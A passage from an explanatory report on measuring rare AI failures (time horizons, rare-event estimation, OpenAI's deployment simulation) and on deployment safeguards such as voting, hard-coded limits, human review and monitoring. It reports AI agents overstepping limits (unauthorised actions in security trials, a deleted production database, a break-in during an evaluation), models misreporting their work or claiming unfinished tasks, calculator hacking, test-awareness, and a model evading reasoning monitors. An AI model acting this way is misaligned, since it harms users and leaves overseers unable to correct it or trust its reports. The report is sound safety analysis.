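where β controls how steeply success falls. A steep curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. If the agent fails a few of them anyway, the best fit is a flatter curve, which crosses 80% earlier and 50% later. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with the later model Claude Opus 4.6. When the analysis counted every task below 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The ratio between them rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2. A few failures on easy tasks therefore account for much of the gap for that model, and perhaps for Opus 4.5 as well.

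The 27 minutes also falls in a range where task length is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increased as human time rose from two to 30 minutes. Within that range, a small change in the success rate can move the 80% horizon by many minutes.

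In another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because its method ignored differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Someone replying from METR's side gave METR's estimate as 42 minutes, for what they thought was Opus 4.5 on the newer task set. Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and about five minutes for a randomly chosen one. Those who replied argued that METR's curve already reflects the differences in difficulty, and Moss withdrew his claim that METR's method measured typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR wrote that his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

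### Does an agent become safer as a task goes on?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls with time if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models keep making random errors.

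These results convinced Ord to give up constant hazard and accept that the hazard falls within a task, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But he was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to other models', because a much lower value would have explained its short 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With a κ of 0.6, roughly where Ord saw the models clustering, its 50% horizon implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes would require a κ of about 0.48.

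The average hazard across many tasks can fall over time even if the hazard within each task stays constant. Suppose half of the tasks have a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 50% chance. Overall, 30% of attempts fail in the first hour. Of those that survive each hour, 24% fail in the second and 19% in the third. The average falls because attempts at the harder tasks tend to fail sooner, so the easier tasks make up a growing share of those that remain. Ord's 2025 paper mentions this possibility in a footnote.

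Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard is constant, an agent's chance of succeeding in both of two runs of a one-hour task should equal its chance of completing a two-hour task, because it has as much opportunity to fail in each case. If the hazard falls with time, the agent should do worse on the two short runs, because both include the risky beginning. If the hazard rises, the agent should do better on the short runs.

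The same reasoning predicts that the task length at which four runs all succeed half of the time should be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data, and found signs of a rising one for the five leading models in the older data. In the newer data, the signs of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

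A rising hazard could mean that errors compound. It could also mean that a task taking people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI, even if the agent's risk doesn't change during the work. METR never tests the same task at several lengths, so its data can't separate these explanations. Zhao's method also assumes that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though Zhao reports checking the proofs personally.

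The gap between 93 and 27 minutes is therefore a reason to doubt Ord's original formula for predicting high reliability, but it is weak evidence about how errors accumulate during a task. It also can't settle LeCun's argument, since a mix of tasks could produce a similar gap even if the hazard were constant within each task and differed only between tasks.

### Beyond 80% reliability

Many jobs need much more than 80% reliability, and the choice of curve matters even more for them. The table shows what three curves imply, given Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

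| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's curve, set to match 27 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

The 99% figures are all extrapolations into a range where a few odd failures on trivial tasks can dominate the result. The order of the curves can also change when each is fitted to the full data. Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's curve does, and he calls horizons at this level deeply uncertain.

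The results may not apply to other kinds of work either. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen. An agent that can complete programming tasks that take hours may therefore fail at on-screen tasks that take minutes, such as clicking through forms.

A better curve can't make up for a lack of data on rare failures. Hamilton compared two curves and estimates that telling them apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, whereas METR's set has about 230.

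## How can a rare failure be measured before release?

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on a sample of requests. If every test goes well, the failure rate per use is probably low, but it may not be zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

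After 1,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3,000 per million uses. A developer would need about three million tests with no failures to lower it to one per million. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same rule in reverse. If a behaviour occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

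The rule works only if the tests are a random sample of what users will send and if somebody notices every failure. A thousand runs of one prompt bound the failure rate for that prompt only. If the model always gives the same output for that prompt, the thousand runs count as one test.

Estimating a failure rate takes far more tests than showing that it is below some limit. An estimate with a standard error of 10% of the rate needs about 100 observed failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this means about 100 billion runs for a failure that occurs once in a billion runs.

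### The same problem in aircraft software

Aircraft software engineers have faced this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

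The two NASA researchers also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that combining tests with other evidence, such as an analysis of the software's structure, supports stronger claims than tests alone, but not claims this strong. The difficulty is also recognised in the international safety standard IEC 61508, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

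Flight-control software has to run for hours to cover hours of flight, but a developer can test a chatbot faster by sending requests to many copies at once. A large company could probably run a few million tests before a release. But a person or a program also has to judge each answer, and a chatbot's advice is harder to judge than the output of most software.

### Forecasting from answers that nearly went wrong

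A test that records only success or failure discards useful information. Two prompts may both get a safe answer even though the model had a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to one and a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a harmful answer to the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Anthropic, uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a particular query produces a given behaviour.

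For a fixed sentence, a program can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, without sampling any answers. The researchers then look at the most dangerous queries in the test set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they expect roughly a straight-line relationship:

$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = c + d\ln n$$

The method fits c and d to the ten riskiest test queries, then extends the line to a larger number of queries. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict record floods, gives some reason to expect such a line.

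Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, one query in 10,000 will exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed about 1.7%. A developer whose 1,000 test queries all got safe answers could therefore expect much riskier queries after release.

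Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

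Across all the settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Relying on only ten queries also makes a forecast sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

The researchers also forecast the chance that the model would give at least one harmful answer if it answered each query once. This chance could be high even when no single query was very risky, because many small probabilities added up. In another experiment, they forecast whether unusual system prompts would lead a model to answer multiple-choice questions by choosing options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but a model's choices in such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

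The method aims to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as the developer tests. The researchers couldn't check it at the scale of a real service, because that would have required millions or billions of queries. Most of their tests also tracked one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words.

### Making the rare answer common, then correcting for it

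To count harmful answers however they are worded, researchers have to sample answers and judge them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first did this by brute force, sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five fairly small models. The requests used no tricks to get around safety training. The table shows the share of requests for which a judging program flagged at least one answer as harmful.

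| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

False alarms may have inflated the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of the requests would have at least one flagged answer even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

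Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers turned to importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then give each answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{A(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here k is the number of sampled answers, P(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model, and A(x) is its probability under the altered one. The judge sets h(x) to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

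Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the altered model gives one in 20% of runs. In 500 runs, the original model would probably produce no harmful answers, while the altered model would produce about 100. If each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

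In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. The brute-force estimates they compared against are uncertain at such low rates, since 10,000 samples would contain only about one failure.

The efficient estimates also made it practical to study how rewording a request changes the risk. Another model paraphrased each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor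 predictor of how often the model will give harmful answers when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

Estimates for many prompts are more useful. The researchers used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which probably made prediction easier.

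The researchers' method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. They tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before responding.

### Down to one in a billion

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely fails in some of the ways the original does. Suppose half of the original's failures come from one kind of answer that the altered model almost never gives. Most estimates will then be about half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will reveal the problem. Long answers also make the weights less stable, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. A 1% difference in the same direction at each of 500 tokens changes the weight by a factor of about 145.

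Yang and colleagues developed a version of this method that limits how far the altered model drifts from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from a version of GPT-2 gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The 128 samples don't include the computing needed to prepare the altered model. Including it, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the simplest kind of event.

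The events were simple, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a short text. The researchers could therefore check their estimates by adding up the token's probability at each step of ordinary runs, even if the model never produced it. That check isn't available for an event like an agent deleting a customer's database. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion weights, so the result doesn't show that anyone can measure a one-in-a-billion failure in a commercial agent.

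Several other methods appeared in 2026. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their program pauses at intervals and uses signals from inside the model to shift computation towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages. For example, if there are four stages and one run in 100 gets from each stage to the next, the full event has a probability of one in 100 million, but no stage is hard to observe in runs that have reached the one before it.

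*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics that repeatedly modify existing texts to move towards rarer ones. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000. They were comparing it with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

### Replaying real conversations with the new model

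All of these methods need a set of queries, and the resulting failure rate depends heavily on which ones the researchers choose. OpenAI addresses this by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure, which the company made public in June 2026.

The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message. OpenAI's unreleased candidate model then writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as sexual content that OpenAI prohibits or false claims about using a tool. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade real replies in the same way and compare the results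 with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. These came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that connects through the API, so the rates don't describe all use of OpenAI's models.

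Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of conventional tests.

### How accurate were OpenAI's forecasts?

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a collection of real prompts that had caused problems in earlier models. They checked whether each method correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common in the next model. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%.

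These percentages come from 13 predictions by each method, all about prohibited content. The simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts got seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. None of the models had failed on the extremism prompts, so the results gave no indication of a rise or fall. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

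Predicting the actual rates was harder. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming each behaviour would be as common as with GPT-5.2. The simulation had the smaller error for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error was slightly larger (p = 0.66 in a test for an advantage). It did better on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the smaller error for eight of 11, but a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change that much.

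The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies. They are rare public measurements of how often a widely used chatbot misbehaves in live traffic.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
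| Prohibited sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It was badly wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

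OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replayed rates should have matched the real ones, so any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the simulation's software differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

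The researchers made some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the real results. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures, which made the simulation look less impressive than it had in the April analysis.

### Agents and very rare failures

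Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

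The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks from coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff. A third model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with the full one, which is little better than guessing. They had adjusted the simulator over several rounds to pass this kind of check, so another kind might still find differences.

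The simulation also can't find failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI says these experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to the inputs.

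### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private data, so the company also tried the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to release. Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would show less of a behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

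Sheahan and Carroll extended this test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

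Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise, for example, that the model knew it was making something up. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misleading or deceptive behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The increase was much larger for some behaviours, including concealed uncertainty.

Public data such as WildChat can therefore give outsiders a rough idea of which problems are common in ordinary chats. But checking the forecasts required OpenAI's private measurements, and nobody has shown that WildChat works equally well for other companies' models.

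### What the tests can still miss

If a new model can suddenly handle legal work or control a computer, people will send it requests that hardly appear in last month's conversations. Changes in use caused only modest errors in OpenAI's forecasts, but the GPT-5 models were fairly similar to each other. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

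People also adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers choose their queries without reacting to the answers, but a real attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. Someone who finds a prompt that works can post it online, and thousands of others may copy it the same day. A harmful answer that was extremely rare in past conversations can then become common without any change to the model. OpenAI's simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how a user would respond to that reply. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

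Grader errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose 10 of 100,000 replies are harmful, and a grader catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies. It will flag about 109 replies, nearly 11 times the true number of harmful ones. If the grader missed half of all failures but raised no false alarms, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no flagged failures would be 6/n instead of 3/n.

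Comparing forecasts with live traffic may not expose these errors. OpenAI used the same grader before and after release, so the forecast would still look accurate if the grader made a mistake equally often both times. Some of OpenAI's graders also rely on the model's written reasoning and could miss deception if future models left their intentions out of that reasoning.

Finally, a grader can count only the behaviours it is set up to detect, so OpenAI also ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a simulation of GPT-5.1, this search would have found calculator hacking before release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They concluded that any new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in at most about one conversation in 35,000.

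That conclusion assumes that the search detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The main evidence for this is calculator hacking, which was fairly common. A subtler problem, such as slightly biased advice on one topic, could appear hundreds of times without any single reply looking wrong.

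## What should those who deploy these models do about the unpredictability that remains?

A company that deploys a model will rarely know its exact failure rate, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide how much the model may do on its own. The company also needs to know how often it will use the model, how much harm a failure does, and whether somebody is likely to notice while there is still time to undo it. Together these give the expected loss:

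$$L = N\,p\,[\,d\,c + (1-d)\,h\,]$$

N is the number of uses, p is the failure rate per use, and d is the chance that somebody catches a failure in time. c is the cost of correcting a failure caught in time, and h is the harm from one that isn't. If a failure is irreversible, d is zero however quickly somebody notices it.

### Drafting e-mails and paying invoices

Suppose a company uses one model to draft e-mails to customers, which an employee reads before sending, and another to approve invoices without review. The numbers below are invented.

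| | E-mail drafts | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Failures caught in time | 80% | 50% |
| Cost of a caught failure | $1 | $50 |
| Cost of a missed failure | $20 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $2,400 | $10,250 |

The payment model loses about four times as much money, but to judge these losses the company needs to compare them with those of the process it is replacing. Suppose an employee needs six minutes to write an e-mail and two minutes to check one drafted by the model, at $30 an hour. If employees make a serious error in 2% of the e-mails they write, and nobody checks those, the old process costs $30,000 in wages and $4,000 in errors. The new one costs $10,000 in wages and $2,400 in errors. The model makes more errors than the employees did, but only 100 a month reach customers, down from 200.

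The payment model looks even better on this measure. If a clerk spends five minutes on each invoice and gets 0.5% of them wrong, with the same chance of recovery, the old process costs $76,250 a month.

But the formula gives only an average. Suppose a fraudster finds wording that makes the model approve any invoice, and sends 200 invoices for $2,000 each over a weekend. That would have to happen about once every six months to cancel the saving, but a single $400,000 loss could bankrupt a small company. Fraudsters fool clerks too, but a clerk might become suspicious by the tenth invoice, and a trick that works on one clerk may not work on the next.

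Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in their customer-service tests, although severe violations were rare. They argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if someone checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

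A fair comparison tests the model and employees on the same cases. A model tested on tidy invoices will look better than a clerk who gets the messy ones. Many companies have never measured their employees' error rates. Sometimes the right comparison is with ordinary software. If an invoice matches a purchase order exactly, a few lines of code can approve it, and a language model only adds risk.

### Voting over several answers

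One way to lower p is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2022) called this self-consistency. If each of five answers is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.9^3\,0.1^2+\binom{5}{4}0.9^4\,0.1+0.9^5 \approx 0.991$$

The vote takes five times the computing, and it cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.9% only if the errors are independent. The table shows three models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

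| Where the errors occur | Wrong after a vote of five |
|---|---|
| 10% of answers to every question | 0.9% |
| 2% of answers to most questions, 82% of answers to one question in ten | 9.6% |
| Every answer to one question in ten | 10% |

Voting barely helps the second model, because it removes errors that were already rare and makes the common ones slightly more likely. Deployers can find out which kind of model they have by running a sample of real cases several times each and checking the answers.

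Disagreement between the answers can also serve as a warning. The company could let the model act only when all five answers agree and send every other case to a person. With the first model, about 41% of cases would go to a person, which is a lot of work, but unanimous errors would be extremely rare. With the third model, the five answers would always agree, so no cases would go to a person and every error would go through.

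### Fixed formats and fixed rules

Software that acts on a model's output usually needs it in a fixed format, which constrained decoding enforces. Before the model generates each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the probabilities of the valid ones. The output will have the right fields unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

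The fields can still contain false information, such as a valid date that is not the invoice's date. The mask can also hide a useful signal. Suppose the format allows only "approve" or "deny", but a purchase order is missing. The model assigns a probability of 96% to the start of a question asking for it, 3% to "approve" and 1% to "deny". After masking, it approves the payment with a probability of 75%, and the software has no sign that anything was missing. Adding a third option, such as "ask a person", solves this particular problem.

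Rules that must always hold belong in ordinary code. In the payment example, the model should only propose payments. A separate program would check that the payee is on an approved list, that nobody has already paid the invoice, and that the day's total for that payee is below $5,000. The weekend fraud would then cost at most $10,000 per payee.

This works only if the agent has no other way to move the money. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A database account without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion, whatever the model wrote. In cybersecurity trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without the researchers' authorisation in 10 of 122 runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release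 after tests*. Some tasks were difficult or impossible as set, and some agents that got stuck looked for a way around the obstacle.

Code can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down precisely. It can check that a refund is below $100, but not whether the customer deserves one.

### How many errors do human reviewers miss?

Companies usually rely on people to catch the errors that code can't recognise. The 80% in the e-mail example may be optimistic. In an experiment by Panko (1999), 60 students looked for errors he had planted in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. The groups would have found 95% if each member had an independent 63% chance of noticing each error. Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, much as repeated samples from a model do.

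People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves, though fewer errors get through overall. At the rates in this study, missed targets would fall from 3.5% of pictures to 0.3%. Fleck and Mitroff later found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last response, so some of the misses were probably hasty keypresses. Someone who has approved 300 payments in a row could make the same slip, and a short delay before each payment goes out would give them time to cancel it.

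A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may also adopt its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 46% of the time, and the least experienced did so 20% of the time.

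None of these experiments tested how well people check a chatbot's prose, so we can't take a value of d from them for the e-mail example. A company can measure its own d by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers find.

A deployer might also ask people to review only the cases where the model is unsure. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it fails than when it succeeds. If its confidence were unrelated to failure, reviewing the least confident 10% of cases would find only about 10% of the failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks but not on research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. The models' average confidence has become more accurate on both kinds of task, but a reviewer can't use that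 average to choose which cases to check.

### Versions, logs and monitoring

Pinning a version means requesting a dated release of a model instead of the newest one. This gives deployers time to test a replacement, but providers eventually retire old versions, and something may have changed even if the label hasn't. Deployers therefore need to save a set of test cases and rerun them before every switch and periodically in between. OpenAI does something similar when it checks that GPT-6 Astra resists the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that testers found earlier.

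A useful log records every action, with the input, model version and settings an engineer needs to recreate a failure. Logs don't prevent the first failure, and they often contain personal data the company has to protect.

Monitoring takes time to reveal a change. If the payment model's failure rate tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, expected failures would rise from about two a week to seven. At the old rate, about 1% of weeks would have seven or more failures, so a manager would have good reason to investigate after one such week. But this assumes that the manager hears about every failure. According to UA.News, an OpenAI agent researching health spending gained access to an Australian government website on 18 June, and the company reported it almost three months later. The lawyer Everett Lupton argues there that people can't follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions in a short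 time, so companies also need access limits and automatic shutdown when an agent behaves unusually.

In a staged release, a small group gets the model first, which limits the damage from unforeseen problems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and planned to extend access to others in the same programme over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. That caution has much to do with misuse. A small first stage is a weak way to discover rare failures, because it includes few uses and the chosen customers may not use the model as everybody else will.

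### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Sometimes a developer decides that safeguards around a model aren't enough. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

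The two problems make each other worse. A model that oversteps more often has a higher p, and one that misreports its actions has a lower d, because users who rely on its reports won't know there is anything to undo.

An agent that asks for help at every obstacle is safe but not much use. GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in this respect. It was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and Jain described the balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within scope as difficult.

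The regression is striking because the previous model had done so well. OpenAI had based a test on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. The test measures whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded them in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures or show how the next version will behave.

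OpenAI could keep offering GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less by holding back the model's successor than it would have if it had no other product. News reports of the decision don't give failure rates, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the standard was.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. According to the system card (the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1, so OpenAI seems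 to have accepted some weakness in this area. The new model was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, which gives deployers a reason to monitor its actions as well.

### What the rules require

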